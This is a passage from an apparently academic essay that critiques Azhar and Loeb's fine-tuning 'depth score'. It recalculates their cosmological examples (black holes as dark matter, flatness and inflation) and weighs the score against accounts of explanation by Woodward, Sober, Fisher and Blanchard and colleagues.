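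A larger difficulty is that depth was supposed to distinguish between explanations that are both correct, but in this test we favour the one-parameter model because it is the correct one. If the samples had come from a cut-off bell curve, a small number of them might still have been compatible with an exponential, and D could then have favoured the wrong model. D's agreement with intuition in this case is evidence that it is a reasonable guide to which simple model to try, but much weaker evidence that it measures depth.

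### More data, less depth

In both runs, the true model's score falls from over 0.5 to little more than 0.2 as the data improve. It is easy to see why. For samples from this exponential, the standard error of the average is about 1/√M. The model's average is 1/λ₁, so λ₁ can move by about 1/√M in each direction before the average leaves its error bar. The usable range is therefore about 2/√M, and

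D ≈ 1/[1 + log₁₀(√M/2)].

This gives 0.589 for 100 samples, 0.371 for 10,000 and 0.238 for ten million, close to the values in the table. The actual scores are mostly a little lower because the average of x² must also stay within its error, which can remove up to half of the range. Every hundredfold increase in the number of samples adds 1 to the denominator, so the score falls slowly and reaches 0.1 only at about 4 × 10¹⁸ samples. Its limit is still zero, which means the true model would have a depth score of zero if the data were known perfectly.

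The same will happen to any model whose observable changes smoothly with a parameter, if the modeller uses the experimental error to decide when a change is significant. A measurement ten times more precise makes the usable range ten times narrower and adds 1 to G. The only exceptions are observables that are insensitive to the parameter. The marble's score stays at 1 however precisely one measures its resting place, and the score for long inflation is almost as stable, since a limit on curvature ten times tighter would raise the number of e-folds it needs by only 1.15.

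Azhar and Loeb's defence is that they mainly want to compare models at equal precision. This works within each row of the table, but comparisons across rows can easily mislead. The true model with ten million samples scores 0.222 in the first run, less than the 0.312 that the larger model scores with only 100 samples in the second.

Two of the other uses they suggest are harder to defend in this way. One is to compare how deeply a single model explains different observables. If experimenters know one observable to within ten per cent and another to within a thousandth of one per cent, the second will tend to have a lower score only because they have measured it more precisely. The other is to treat a score well below 1 as a reason to look for a new model. The one-parameter model scored about 0.22 with ten million samples even though it was the true model, so a low score does not necessarily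 mean that a model is missing something.

A modeller could avoid the effect by using Azhar and Loeb's other stopping rule, which counts a change as significant only when it is comparable to the observable itself. The size of the error bars then makes no difference. But the score would concern only the rough size of the observable, while the flatness problem is to explain why a quantity is so close to one particular value.

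### The parameter penalty and predictive accuracy

Scientists have a more familiar reason to be wary of extra parameters. A model with many of them can fit the noise in old data and then predict new data badly. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) reviews when simpler models are better and distinguishes two kinds of simplicity. A model has parsimony by components if it contains few causes, variables or mechanisms. It has parsimony by constraints if only a narrow range of data would fit it. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is parsimonious only by constraints.

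D is closer to parsimony by constraints. A model whose observable hardly changes anywhere in its parameter space can accommodate only one result, as the marble's model can, and it scores close to 1. Components to which the observable is insensitive don't lower the score. D still differs from parsimony by constraints, because it depends on how the observable behaves near the actual parameter values and not on everything the model could have accommodated.

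Dubova and colleagues find that constraints help prediction when they rest on sound assumptions. If most untested drugs do nothing, a model that assumes no effect until evidence shows one will tend to predict well. Constraints hurt when the assumptions are wrong. Aspirin has known effects on the body, so a model that allows for several side effects may well predict better than one that assumes none. Standard methods of choosing between models therefore weigh simplicity against fit. D has no such balance, because once a model is within the chosen bounds, how closely it fits does not affect the score.

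More parameters do not always mean worse predictions either. Dubova and colleagues illustrate this with polynomials fitted to data from a degree-three polynomial. A degree-three fit predicts well and a degree-twenty fit predicts badly, but a degree-one-thousand fit predicts well again. This pattern, called double descent, arises because common fitting procedures tend to produce smooth curves, out of the enormous number that would match the data. It is still unclear how well such models work in entirely new settings.

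The largest polynomial has 1001 coefficients, so its depth score D would be tiny. Even if each coefficient could take any value in four-fifths of its range without upsetting the fit, D would be around 10⁻⁴¹. A model can predict well and still score this badly, because D isn't meant to measure predictive accuracy. Similarly, in the maximum-entropy test with 10,000 samples, the fitted value of λ₂ is typically only a few thousandths, so the two models make almost the same predictions about the next sample, yet one scores three times as high as the other. A preference for the higher score must therefore be justified by the value of insensitivity itself, not by the success of simple models at prediction.

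## How the choice of parameters, ranges and units changes the result

Physicists can write the same equations with different parameters, units and ranges. If the fine-tuning changes each time, it seems to be a property of the description and not of the model. Azhar and Loeb acknowledge this objection, which a critic could raise while accepting all their arithmetic, and agree that an objective account of fine-tuning remains a challenge. Recalculating their examples shows how serious the objection is. The recalculated figures all follow from their formulas, though none appear in their papers.

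### Grams instead of solar masses

In the example of black holes as dark matter, the tuning depends on the unit of mass. The two parameters are the logarithm of the central mass in solar masses, −8.85, and the width of the mass distribution, 0.19. The local measure L multiplies the slope of the observable by |p′|, the length of the parameter vector, which is about 8.85. If the mass is in grams, its logarithm and |p′| are both about 24.45. The slopes stay the same, because changing the unit only adds a constant to every logarithm. L rises by a factor of 2.76, and Order 14 becomes something between Order 36 and Order 39. In Earth masses it would be Order 5 or 6. If the unit is the central mass itself, its logarithm is zero, |p′| is only 0.19, and the tuning drops to Order 1.

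The unit also affects comparisons within the model. Azhar and Loeb found lower orders at most other central masses. But for black holes centred on one solar mass, |p′| is 0.19 in solar masses and 33.3 in grams, so switching to grams multiplies their L by 175. Part of the contrast between the points therefore comes from measuring mass in solar masses. Leaving out |p′| when a parameter is already a logarithm removes this dependence on the unit, because the slope already compares the change in the observable with a fractional change in the mass.

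The global measure G doesn't have this fault, because it divides one length by another along the same line, and a change of unit that shifts or stretches an axis affects both lengths equally. Azhar and Loeb base the depth score D on G, so these changes of unit don't affect D either. Changes that stretch some parts of an axis more than others, such as taking a logarithm, can still change D.

### Logarithms

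In the example of protons in habitable halos, one parameter is the logarithm of the dark energy density. The observed density is about 10⁻¹²³ and its upper limit is 1. If a 17-fold rise in the density cut the fraction of protons in such halos by 90 per cent, that rise would cover 1.2 of the 123 powers of ten between the observed value and the limit, so the one-sided G would be 2. On a linear scale, the same rise would cover about 2 × 10⁻¹²² of the distance to the limit, and G would be 122. If an 8000-fold rise were needed for the same fall, G would be 1.5 on the logarithmic scale and 119 on the linear scale.

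The choice of scale affects the result here much more than the physics does. Knowing where a parameter comes from would help in choosing the scale. If dark energy is the sum of large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel, its value could as easily have been a little higher or lower, and a linear scale is appropriate. If some process fixes its value through an exponential, as the strong force fixes the mass of the proton, a logarithmic scale is better. But by definition, a model does not explain the values of its free parameters, so it gives no basis for choosing between the two scales.

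The flatness of space shows the same dependence. Azhar and Loeb's parameter is the initial Ω. One could instead use the logarithm of the initial deviation from flatness, from −60 to 0. Without inflation, the acceptable values then run from −60 to −52.3, about an eighth of the range. One could also describe each universe by its state today, for example by its present Ω or by its radius of curvature, which is the distance over which the curvature of space becomes noticeable. These are the resulting scores:

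| Parameter | Range | D without inflation | D with 65 e-folds |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ω at the start | 0 to 10 | 0.019 | 1.00 |
| Logarithm of the initial deviation | −60 to 0 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Logarithm of the initial deviation | −1000 to 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Ω today | 0 to 10 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Radius of curvature today, in Hubble lengths | 1 to 1000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A Hubble length is about 14 billion light years. Space looks flat to within present limits if its radius of curvature is more than about 18 Hubble lengths.

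On the logarithmic scale, the older big-bang model does far better than Azhar and Loeb's figure suggests, and how much better depends on where the scale begins. Unlike an ordinary scale, a logarithmic one can't begin at zero deviation, and it has no other natural starting point because the deviation can be as small as one likes. The older model would score 0 if the scale began at −52.3, and its score approaches 1 as the starting point moves further down.

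The sudden jump in inflation's score near 60 e-folds also disappears on the logarithmic scale that begins at −60. Thirty e-folds score 0.80 on that scale, compared with 0.036 on the ordinary one.

The last two rows are harder to defend, because they make the parameter little more than another name for the observable. Saying that space is flat today because its radius of curvature today is large explains nothing. An explanation should start from conditions before the outcome, which rules out these descriptions even though they are mathematically correct. This requirement does not specify how early the conditions have to be. In a model with inflation, one could still use as the parameter the value of Ω at 10⁻³⁴ seconds, just after inflation ends, and the score would be 0.019 with or without inflation.

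### The number of parameters and the direction of the axes

The inflation scores in the table are for a fixed number of e-folds. Treating that number as a parameter with a range of 0 to 120 lowers the best scores to about 0.77. The score falls to 0.71 if the range ends at 100 and to 0.54 if it ends at 70.

The number of e-folds depends on other quantities, such as the starting value of the field that drives inflation and the strength of its potential. If a modeller replaces the number of e-folds with two such quantities, and each could take any value in 40 per cent of its range, inflation scores 0.51. The older model scores 0.53 if its parameter is the logarithm of the initial deviation, with a range from −60 to 0, so it is slightly deeper. Neither choice is absurd, and together they reverse the result of Azhar and Loeb's main test.

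The direction of the axes also matters. In the earlier example, O = a − b, with a = 1000, b = 999 and both free to range from 0 to 2000, G is 3 for each parameter, so D is 1/16, or 0.06. The same model can be described by the sum and difference of a and b. The observable does not depend on the sum, so G for the sum is 0. With the sum held fixed, the difference can range from −1999 to 1999 and must stay between 0 and 2, so its G is 3.3. D is now 0.23, almost four times as high. The highest G over all directions, which Azhar and Loeb reported in 2018, is the same in both descriptions. D depends on the choice of axes because it multiplies the values along each axis.

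Sometimes the axes have an obvious physical meaning. If a is the weight of a loaded van and b is its weight when empty, the sensible parameters are the weight of the van and the weight of the parcel in it, because the two can vary independently. If parcels weigh up to two kilograms, the observable stays within one kilogram of its actual value for any parcel, and D is 1. Physicists rarely know this much about how the constants of nature could vary.

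### Infinite ranges

All these calculations need a finite range. In *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument* (2001), the philosophers Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup objected that arguments about the fine-tuning of life often have no justification for assuming one. If a constant could take any positive value, and equal intervals are equally likely, the probabilities of the infinitely many intervals cannot add up to 1. They also argued that, over an infinite range, a constant that could change by a factor of a billion without preventing life would be as improbable as one that had to be exact.

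The flatness example shows how the assumed range of Ω changes the depth score. After 60 e-folds, initial values of Ω between about 0.6 and 3.2 are acceptable. The score is 0.63 if Ω could have been anything up to 10, 0.15 if it could have been anything up to a million, and 0 if it had no upper limit. After 61 e-folds, every initial value above about 0.16 is acceptable, so with no upper limit the score rises from 0 (no depth) to 1 (the greatest possible depth).

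Jeffrey Koperski replied to McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup in *Should We Care about Fine-Tuning?* (2005), looking for a sounder basis for such judgements. Azhar and Loeb cite both papers and conclude that it would be wrong to remain agnostic about fine-tuning. They answer the objection about the size of the range by appealing to the limits of effective theories, but this does not show how to weight the values within the range, and the weighting made the difference between 0.019 and 0.53.

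### A measure that physics supplies

Classical mechanics already provides one way to weight possibilities. It describes the state of a system by positions and momenta, and the possible states form a space in which each region has a definite volume. As the system evolves, a region may change shape, but its volume stays the same, a result known as Liouville's theorem. In 1987 Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart extended this volume to whole histories of the universe in general relativity.

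Carroll and Tam (2010), in *Unitary Evolution and Cosmological Fine-Tuning*, applied their measure to the flatness problem. They considered universes that are the same everywhere and in every direction. Near flatness, the weight of a universe turns out to be proportional to

1/|Ω_k|^(5/2), where Ω_k = 1 − Ω.

A uniform weighting gives deviations from flatness between 0.001 and 0.01 ten times less weight than deviations between 0.01 and 0.1. The weighting that Carroll and Tam used gives the smaller deviations about 32 times more weight, and the weight rises by the same factor with each further tenfold step towards flatness. The total weight of the nearly flat universes is therefore infinite, while that of the noticeably curved ones is finite if something limits how strong the curvature can be. Carroll and Tam concluded that almost all such universes are flat and that the flatness problem,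 as usually understood, does not exist. The apparent problem came from assuming without argument that all values of the initial curvature were equally likely.

If one used these weights in the probabilistic version of Azhar and Loeb's score, the older big-bang model would score 1 for flatness, and inflation could not score higher.

Carroll and Tam conclude more generally from Liouville's theorem that the set of histories that lead to a universe like ours has the same volume whatever happens in the early universe. Inflation can change which starting conditions lead here but "cannot make" the set of those conditions "any larger". In Azhar and Loeb's calculation, inflation appears to enlarge the set by a factor of up to about 10⁵³ because they measure Ω on the same scale before and after inflation. The volume in Liouville's theorem does not change in this way.

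The measure does not remove every case of tuning. The early universe was also extremely smooth, and here the weighting is uniform, much as one would have guessed. *In What Sense Is the Early Universe Fine-Tuned?* (Carroll, 2014) reports that among universes as smooth as ours was when it released the cosmic microwave background, only a fraction of about 10^(−66,000,000) were also smooth in their first moments. This figure is the product of a fraction of 10⁻⁶⁶ for each of about a million independent ripples in density. Azhar and Loeb's formula would give a score of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ if smoothness counts as one parameter, and a score below 10^(−1,800,000) if every ripple counts as a parameter.

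### Why the natural measure does not settle the matter

Schiffrin and Wald (2012), in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*, argue that the volume of a region of possible states does not by itself give a probability. Physicists use this measure successfully for a gas in a box because collisions keep moving the gas between states, so it spends more time in larger regions. The universe has not had time to do anything similar on its largest scales. Treating volume as a probability there would require supposing that a "blindfolded creator" threw a dart at a board of possible universes, which Schiffrin and Wald regard as an unsupported hypothesis.

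They also object to using the measure to infer the past. A half-melted ice cube in a glass of warm water used to be larger. Yet the great majority of molecular arrangements that look like this did not come from a larger ice cube, since that would require a very special earlier state. In any world where entropy increases, the real history is extremely rare among those compatible with the present. So we should expect a tiny fraction like Carroll's, and it is not clear that it needs further explanation.

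A third difficulty is that the total volume is infinite. Schiffrin and Wald illustrate this by asking how likely a whole number is to be even. Counting in the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4, gives a probability of one half. Counting two odd numbers for each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, gives one third, although every number still appears exactly once. To get a probability from an infinite total, one must impose a cut-off and then gradually remove it, and the answer can depend on the cut-off.

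Using the same measure, Gibbons and Neil Turok found in 2008 that a long period of inflation was extremely improbable, while Carroll and Tam found in 2010 that it was almost certain. The results differ because they limited the size of the universe at different times. In a simple model of a flat universe, the measure gives each universe a weight proportional to the cube of its size. If the limit is imposed early, and the field driving inflation has a mass of a millionth of the Planck mass, about 99.999 per cent of universes inflate by 60 e-folds or more. If the limit is imposed after inflation, a universe that expanded by 60 e-folds must have started e⁶⁰ times smaller, which reduces its weight by a factor of about 10⁷⁸.

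Curiel (2015), in *Measure, Topology and Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology*, finds plausible physical reasons for both procedures and traces the problem to the idea of a typical universe. A feature is typical if most universes similar to ours have it, which requires a measure to define "most" and a notion of closeness to define "similar". The universes that general relativity permits form a space with infinitely many dimensions, because space can curve differently at every point. Curiel shows that no useful measure on such a space fits with any reasonable notion of closeness. Physicists can define one only for families of universes with a few adjustable numbers, such as the perfectly uniform universes in the calculations of flatness, and then its total is infinite.

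Carroll and Tam's result about flatness is more secure than their result about inflation. Curiel, like Schiffrin and Wald, accepts that a probability of 1 is unambiguous when everything outside a set has a finite total measure. Nearly flat universes meet this condition as long as the curvature is limited, so the choice of cut-off matters less here. Gibbons and Turok, however, dealt with the infinity by discarding the flat universes and keeping the curved ones. Carroll has since conceded that the 2010 method of removing the infinity was faulty, because its results depended on when it was applied. He says that later work corrected this, and maintains that flat universes are generic.

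A more basic limitation is that no real universe is perfectly uniform. Carroll and Tam accept that the infinite weight at zero curvature therefore has "no immediate physical relevance", and present it mainly as a warning against relying on intuition. Carroll's argument for using the measure requires only that states which look unnatural by this standard might provide clues to a better theory, not that anything chose the universe at random.

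Other theorists have tried to avoid the infinity. *Entropy and the Typicality of Universes* (2015) constructs a smaller space of solutions with a finite total, but acknowledges that nobody knows the probability of any particular solution. *A measure on the set of compact Friedmann-Lemaitre-Robertson-Walker models* (2009) questions the common assumption that an exactly flat universe must have zero probability. Carroll and Tam's measure gives such universes all the probability.

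### Whether flatness needs explaining

Some critics of the flatness problem do not rely on any measure. Singal (2016), in *Horizon, homogeneity and flatness problems*, points out that the tiny initial deviation from flatness has little to do with how flat space is now. A universe with a tenth of the critical density today would be strongly curved, yet Azhar and Loeb's equations imply that it too started with a deviation of only about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁹. Singal concludes that the argument from tuning amounts to rejecting every curved universe in advance.

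This conclusion goes too far, but the observation shows what the score measures. If the aim were only to explain why the density today is within a factor of ten of the critical value, with Ω free to start anywhere between 0 and 10, G would already be about 49.8. Requiring space to be as flat as observed raises G only to 53.0. So almost all of the tuning is needed for a universe of this age to be neither nearly empty nor already collapsed, and only about 3 of the 53 powers of ten are needed for flatness itself.

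Holman (2018), in *How Problematic is the Near-Euclidean Spatial Geometry of the Large-Scale Universe?*, argues that near-flatness is no more puzzling than other coincidences on which life depends, such as the approximate strengths of gravity and electromagnetism, and that it involves no fine-tuning of the kind usually claimed. Holman (2022), in *Spatial Geometry of the Large-Scale Universe*, adds that the usual inference from near-flatness to a flatness problem is deeply problematic. Helbig (2011), in *Is there a flatness problem in classical cosmology?*, finds the arguments for a flatness problem vague, whereas there are quantitative arguments against it for at least some models. Helbig adds that inflation may have happened anyway, but it would lose one of its main motivations.

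*A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) describes flatness as an effect of where we observe from. If the whole universe is enormously larger than the part we can see, that part will look flat, as a field does on a round Earth. This in effect makes the size of the universe the parameter, as in the last row of the table. The paper does not explain why the universe should be so large, and a defender of inflation would say that this is the same question as why it looks flat.

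*Cosmic Inflation* (2024) accepts that classical physics has no flatness problem if space is exactly flat, but notes that quantum accounts of how the universe began usually predict some curvature.

These critics show that the figure of one part in 10⁵³ cannot by itself establish that the older model lacks a deep explanation of flatness, because the figure depends on an assumption about initial densities that most presentations of the problem do not state. They do not show that the model's explanation is deep.

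### Comparisons that survive

Azhar and Loeb acknowledge that their scores depend on the modeller's choice of parameters, ranges and relevant observables, and that the formulas connect fine-tuning with explanatory depth only once those choices are made. They offer the score mainly as a practical tool for comparing models.

That is a fair defence where physicists agree on the choices. It works less well for the flatness of space, where Carroll and Tam's preferred weighting gives the opposite answer to the usual one. Comparing two models does not always cancel the effect of the choices, since the models may have different parameters, or parameters that refer to different times. Using lengths weights the values as a uniform distribution would, so Azhar and Loeb's account keeps the ambiguity of probabilities in cosmology, although Wolf and Thébault see it as a step towards doing without them.

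Some judgements do not depend on these choices. If an observable is the same for every value of a parameter, G is 0 on any scale, in any units and over any range. The marble in the bowl therefore always scores 1. The pencil on its tip scores less than 1 on any scale that gives some weight to the tilts from which it would fall.

A ranking also holds under any choice of scale or probability distribution when two models share a parameter and the values that work in one include all the values that work in the other. The larger set cannot receive less weight than the smaller one, as long as one uses the same scale and distribution for both models. For example, if the parameter is the density when inflation begins and nothing else counts, sixty e-folds of inflation never explain flatness less deeply than thirty. The size of the difference depends on the scale and distribution, and some choices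 make it zero. This way of comparing models leaves many pairs of explanations unranked, as does Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's definition of a strictly less sensitive explanation.

The comparison between inflation and the older model passes this test only if we also treat the density at the start of inflation and the density at 10⁻³⁴ seconds as the same parameter, with the same range and weights, and leave out whatever determines the number of e-folds. Physicists who find both assumptions reasonable can say that inflation is at least as deep as the older model, but not that it is fifty times deeper.

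Even this would change if astronomers confirmed that space is slightly curved. Suppose again that 1 − Ω today lies between 0.0010 and 0.0032. The sets of initial densities that work after 60 e-folds, after 70 e-folds and without inflation then do not overlap, so none contains another. On the ordinary scale, inflation of about 60 e-folds scored 0.39 and the older model 0.018. On a logarithmic scale, inflation moves the acceptable interval along the axis without widening it. If the logarithm of the initial deviation can be anything from −60 to 10, the older model, 60 e-folds and 65 e-folds all score 0.32.

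## Whether an explanation needs its outcome to depend on the parameters

The marble in the bowl has a depth score D of 1, the maximum, under any choice of scale or range. On Hitchcock and Woodward's theory, a factor explains an outcome only if some intervention on that factor would change the outcome. By that requirement, the release point does not explain where the marble comes to rest, and no parameter explains an observable that is wholly insensitive to it. D therefore reaches its maximum exactly when, on this theory, none of the parameters explains the observable.

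Azhar and Loeb present their own account of explanation as a special case of this theory, so they cannot dismiss it as a rival. They mention the requirement when describing Woodward and Hitchcock's work but omit it from their own form of explanation.

They could point out that few realistic models have a D of exactly 1. After 65 e-folds of inflation, D is 1.00 to two decimal places, and space looks flat today if the initial Ω was above about 0.00007. A universe with a lower initial density would look curved, so changing the density could still change the outcome, which meets Woodward and Hitchcock's requirement. This defence is weak because the initial density makes less difference as the amount of inflation increases. By D's standard the explanation keeps getting deeper, until the density makes no difference and no longer explains anything.

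*Stability, breadth and guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2017) discusses frozen water, much as Marcellesi did. If an explanation cites the exact temperature, the paper calls it "a vice rather than a virtue" that the water would freeze at any temperature below zero, because the cause is then not proportional to the effect. But in a freezer with no settings above zero, the exact temperature would have a D of 1.

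### Necessary to the model, irrelevant to the explanation

In their reply about stock prices, Azhar and Loeb say that a modeller includes only parameters with a role in the model. They give the same answer to the question of why a deep explanation should include parameters that hardly affect the observable. Initial conditions are needed to describe the system, and constants are needed to make physical sense of the model, either by itself or alongside other models it has to agree with. In a model that only summarizes data, each parameter corresponds to a feature of the data that the model has to match.

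That deals with stock prices but not with the marble. Nobody can solve the marble's equation of motion without a release point, so the release point belongs in the model, but it does not follow that the release point belongs in the explanation. To answer the objection, Azhar and Loeb would have to say that something else explains the outcome.

### Equilibrium explanations

The philosopher Elliott Sober described explanations of this kind in his 1983 paper *Equilibrium Explanation*. His main example is the biologist R. A. Fisher's account of why so many species produce sons and daughters in roughly equal numbers.

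Every animal in a sexual species has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation together have as many offspring as the females. If a generation of 20 males and 80 females has 160 offspring, the males average eight each and the females two. A parent who has mostly sons will therefore have more grandchildren than one who has mostly daughters, and any inherited tendency to have sons will spread. If males were in the majority, a tendency to have daughters would spread instead.

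In general, let s be the fraction of sons in the population and r the fraction among one parent's offspring. The number of grandchildren that this parent can expect is proportional to

W = r/s + (1 − r)/(1 − s).

The slope of W with respect to r is 1/s − 1/(1 − s). It is positive when s is below one half, negative when s is above one half, and zero when the sexes are equally common. Natural selection therefore pushes the population towards equal numbers of each sex, whichever sex is more common.

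A detailed causal history would follow the population from its actual starting ratio through every generation. Fisher's account omits this history. It shows that the population would have reached equal numbers of males and females whether it started with 20, 40 or 90 per cent males, and Sober argues that this explains the ratio without identifying the path the population took. The starting ratio has a G of 0, and D is 1. This perfect score is not a problem here, because nobody claims that the starting ratio explains the result. Selection and the fact that every offspring has two parents explain it, just as the shape of the bowl, gravity and friction explain where the marble stops.

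This is the best reply to the objection. On this view, the parameters in D do not always explain the outcome, and some of them are circumstances that turn out not to matter.

### What the outcome depends on instead

The reply works only if the outcome depends on the mechanism, since otherwise Woodward and Hitchcock's requirement would still not be met. In Fisher's case, it does. Suppose that a son costs a parent k times as much to raise as a daughter. A parent can then exchange one son for k daughters, and selection equalizes the total spending on each sex, not the numbers. The fraction of sons settles at

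s = 1/(1 + k),

which is one half if the costs are equal and one third if a son costs twice as much. Mating habits matter too. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that if the young of n mothers mate only with one another before the daughters leave, selection favours a fraction of sons equal to (n − 1)/2n. With two mothers, that is a quarter. Brothers in such a group compete for the same few mates, so extra sons bring a parent little benefit.

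To some extent, the sensitivity has just moved from the starting point to the mechanism. Suppose that k could be anything from 0.1 to 10, and that the sexes count as roughly equal in number if 45 to 55 per cent of offspring are male. Then k has to lie between 0.82 and 1.22, which gives a G of 1.4 and lowers D from 1 to 0.42. The dependence is weak, however, since near equal costs a one per cent rise in the cost of a son lowers the fraction of sons by only half a per cent.

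In cosmology, the corresponding dependence is steeper. By Azhar and Loeb's equations, a universe that begins inflating with two thirds of the critical density would be within about 0.2 per cent of the critical density today if inflation lasted 60 e-folds, but would have only two per cent of the critical density if it lasted 55. Flatness therefore depends on how long inflation lasts, but any duration above about 60 e-folds is long enough, so the duration does not have to be set precisely.

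An equilibrium explanation therefore reduces fine-tuning only if its mechanism needs less careful adjustment than the starting point did. D can show this only if the modeller includes the mechanism's parameters. A modeller who includes the starting ratio of males to females but not the resources needed to raise them gets a perfect score only by omitting the mechanism that explains the outcome. When the mechanism is a law of nature, there may be no parameter to include, even if a slightly different law would have produced another outcome.

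### Breadth and guidance

Blanchard and colleagues offer a way to describe what a finely tuned explanation lacks. They start from Woodward's idea that a causal generalization is better if it is stable, meaning it holds in many different background circumstances. A background circumstance is anything the stated cause and effect give no information about. They argue that the term "stability" covers two separate virtues.

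Suppose a certain gene leads people to take risks, and Mary, who has it, went bungee-jumping. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" is true only of people who can afford it and live near a suitable place. "The gene causes risk-taking" is true in many more circumstances, because people who cannot bungee-jump may drive recklessly instead. Blanchard and colleagues call this virtue "breadth".

Suppose that John has heart disease and high cholesterol. Only low-density cholesterol causes heart disease, so "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" is a better generalization than "high cholesterol causes heart disease". It is better because it states a condition that the other leaves out, a virtue called guidance. It is no broader, since both generalizations hold in exactly the same cases.

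The pencil and the marble differ in breadth. "Putting a marble in this bowl makes it come to rest here" holds wherever in the bowl the marble starts, while "Standing a pencil on its point keeps it upright for five seconds" is almost always false. Adding "with a tilt below 10⁻²³ radians" makes the pencil claim reliable, just as adding "low-density" does for the cholesterol claim. The explanation then has plenty of guidance, since it states exactly what the outcome depends on, but still has very little breadth. D penalizes the lack of breadth and does not reward the guidance.

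Blanchard and colleagues also sort earlier theories by this distinction. They find that Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth covers guidance but does not accommodate breadth, while Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's "non-sensitivity" covers only breadth. Azhar and Loeb say they are making a dimension of Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's account precise. If Blanchard and colleagues are right, that dimension concerns changes in the background while the explanatory factors keep their actual values, whereas Azhar and Loeb change the explanatory factors themselves. The two approaches agree only if one first treats the parameter as part of the background, as an equilibrium explanation does.

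Which virtue matters more depends on what the explanation is for. Pregnancy, smoking and birth control pills can all cause blood clots, which can cause a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. A scientist who wants to reduce embolisms in the whole population needs the broad generalization that clots cause them. Someone designing a test for pregnant women needs to know the conditions under which pregnancy leads to an embolism. Similarly, a physicist who had to keep a pencil upright would want to know the limit on its tilt, and would learn nothing useful from the marble.

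The two virtues can also conflict. A treatment might usually cure people with one variant of a gene, but cure some people with another variant and harm others with that variant, without doctors being able to predict which. Restricting the claim that the treatment works to the first group makes the claim more reliable, but leaves out some patients the treatment would have cured. Blanchard and colleagues are inclined to count both virtues as part of good explanation, though they do not try to prove it.

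They also argue that mechanisms often explain through guidance. Nerve cells communicate by releasing chemicals that cross a narrow gap and attach to receptors on the next cell. The separate steps rarely hold in circumstances where the whole process doesn't, so learning about them adds little breadth. But it tells us when communication will fail, for example when a drug already occupies the receptors. Fisher's mechanism provides both breadth and guidance, since it shows that the outcome depends on the resources needed to raise a son but not on the starting ratio.

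### How much detail to leave out

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, doubts that Woodward's theory can use breadth to favour general explanations over detailed ones. Many good explanations cite high-level causes, such as a criminal's anger or a rise in interest rates, without mentioning particles. But if the best explanation is the one that answers the most questions about what would have happened if things had been different, an explanation that describes the particles is always better, because it includes more of the things on which the outcome depends.

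Woodward's remedy is proportionality, the requirement that a cause be just enough for its effect. Franklin-Hall argues that this requirement, taken literally, gives no reason to prefer one level of explanation over another. For example, a car might crash after taking a bend at 50 miles per hour. One explanation uses a variable with two values, over 30 miles per hour and not over 30, while another uses the values exactly 50 and exactly 20. In both, changing the value changes whether the car crashes, although the second seems far too specific.

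Adding a requirement that the values cover every possible speed would exclude the second variable. Franklin-Hall argues, however, that this requirement favors explanations so general that they are almost empty. Balancing it against stability also fails to produce the explanations that scientists actually give. On this view, the underlying fault is that Woodward's theory allows almost anything to count as a variable.

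Azhar and Loeb's score has a similar weakness. Suppose the parameter for the pencil had only two values, "balanced well enough" and "not balanced well enough". Half the possible values would then keep the pencil upright, and D would be 0.77 instead of 0.04. Azhar and Loeb require parameters to be numbers on a continuous scale, which rules out this variable, but one could stretch the scale until the suitable tilts filled half of it. A preference for insensitive explanations therefore needs an independent standard for what counts as a reasonable parameter, and neither D nor Woodward's theory provides one.

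### Sensitivity without a defect

Some explanations are very sensitive to their parameters, and no one objects to this. Azhar and Loeb give deterministic chaos as an example, but set it aside because they have no suggestion for what a less finely tuned model would look like.

A simple example shows why a deeper explanation may not exist. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, discard any whole-number part, and repeat. Knowing the result after fifty steps to within 0.05 requires knowing the starting number to within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Here G is about 16 and D is about 0.06. Any correct account of this process has to be equally sensitive, because the process itself is. A weather model in which small differences always died away would similarly be less finely tuned than current models, but it would be wrong. "Sacrifice" is a misleading word for such cases, since no deeper correct explanation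 was available.

In the same process, the average of all the results approaches one half for almost every starting number. Azhar and Loeb's formula gives D = 0 for this average, although one would expect 1. Some starting numbers, such as 0.5 and 0.375, reach 0 after a few steps and stay there, so their long-run average is 0. Such numbers exist arbitrarily close to every starting number, and the formula stops measuring at the first value that gives a significantly different result. The usable range is therefore zero, even though a starting number chosen at random would give an average of one half with probability 1. Their probabilistic version uses the same stopping rule and has the same problem.

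Particular historical events are another exception. In Sarajevo in 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke dead. A slightly different route might have saved him, which is a reason to mention the wrong turn, not a fault in the explanation. Someone who asks why a European war broke out that summer may reasonably want an explanation that depends less on a driver's mistake, and historians disagree about whether there is one. Azhar and Loeb make a similar distinction about life. Any particular person's existence is finely tuned, but people call the universe fine-tuned only because of the supposed sensitivity of life in general.

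An article in Zygon, a journal of religion and science, extends the point to physics as a whole, building on Cory Juhl's argument that anything with many independent causes will be sensitive to some of them. Physics describes an enormous variety of systems with a few basic ingredients and equations, so the same constants matter in many places. Brown dwarfs, for example, are objects between planets and stars in mass, with cores hot enough to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The minimum mass for this fusion depends on how tightly deuterium nuclei hold together and on the rates of several nuclear reactions. Such dependencies are an inevitable result of successfully joining nuclear physics to astronomy in one theory.

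If this is right, D can penalize physics for being unified. Suppose an explanation of brown dwarfs had twenty parameters, each of which could take any value in a third of its range. Its score would be about 0.0004, a hundredth of the score of the pencil on its tip. Yet most physicists would think it a much better explanation than the pencil's, because astronomers can measure its parameters independently and use them to explain many other things.

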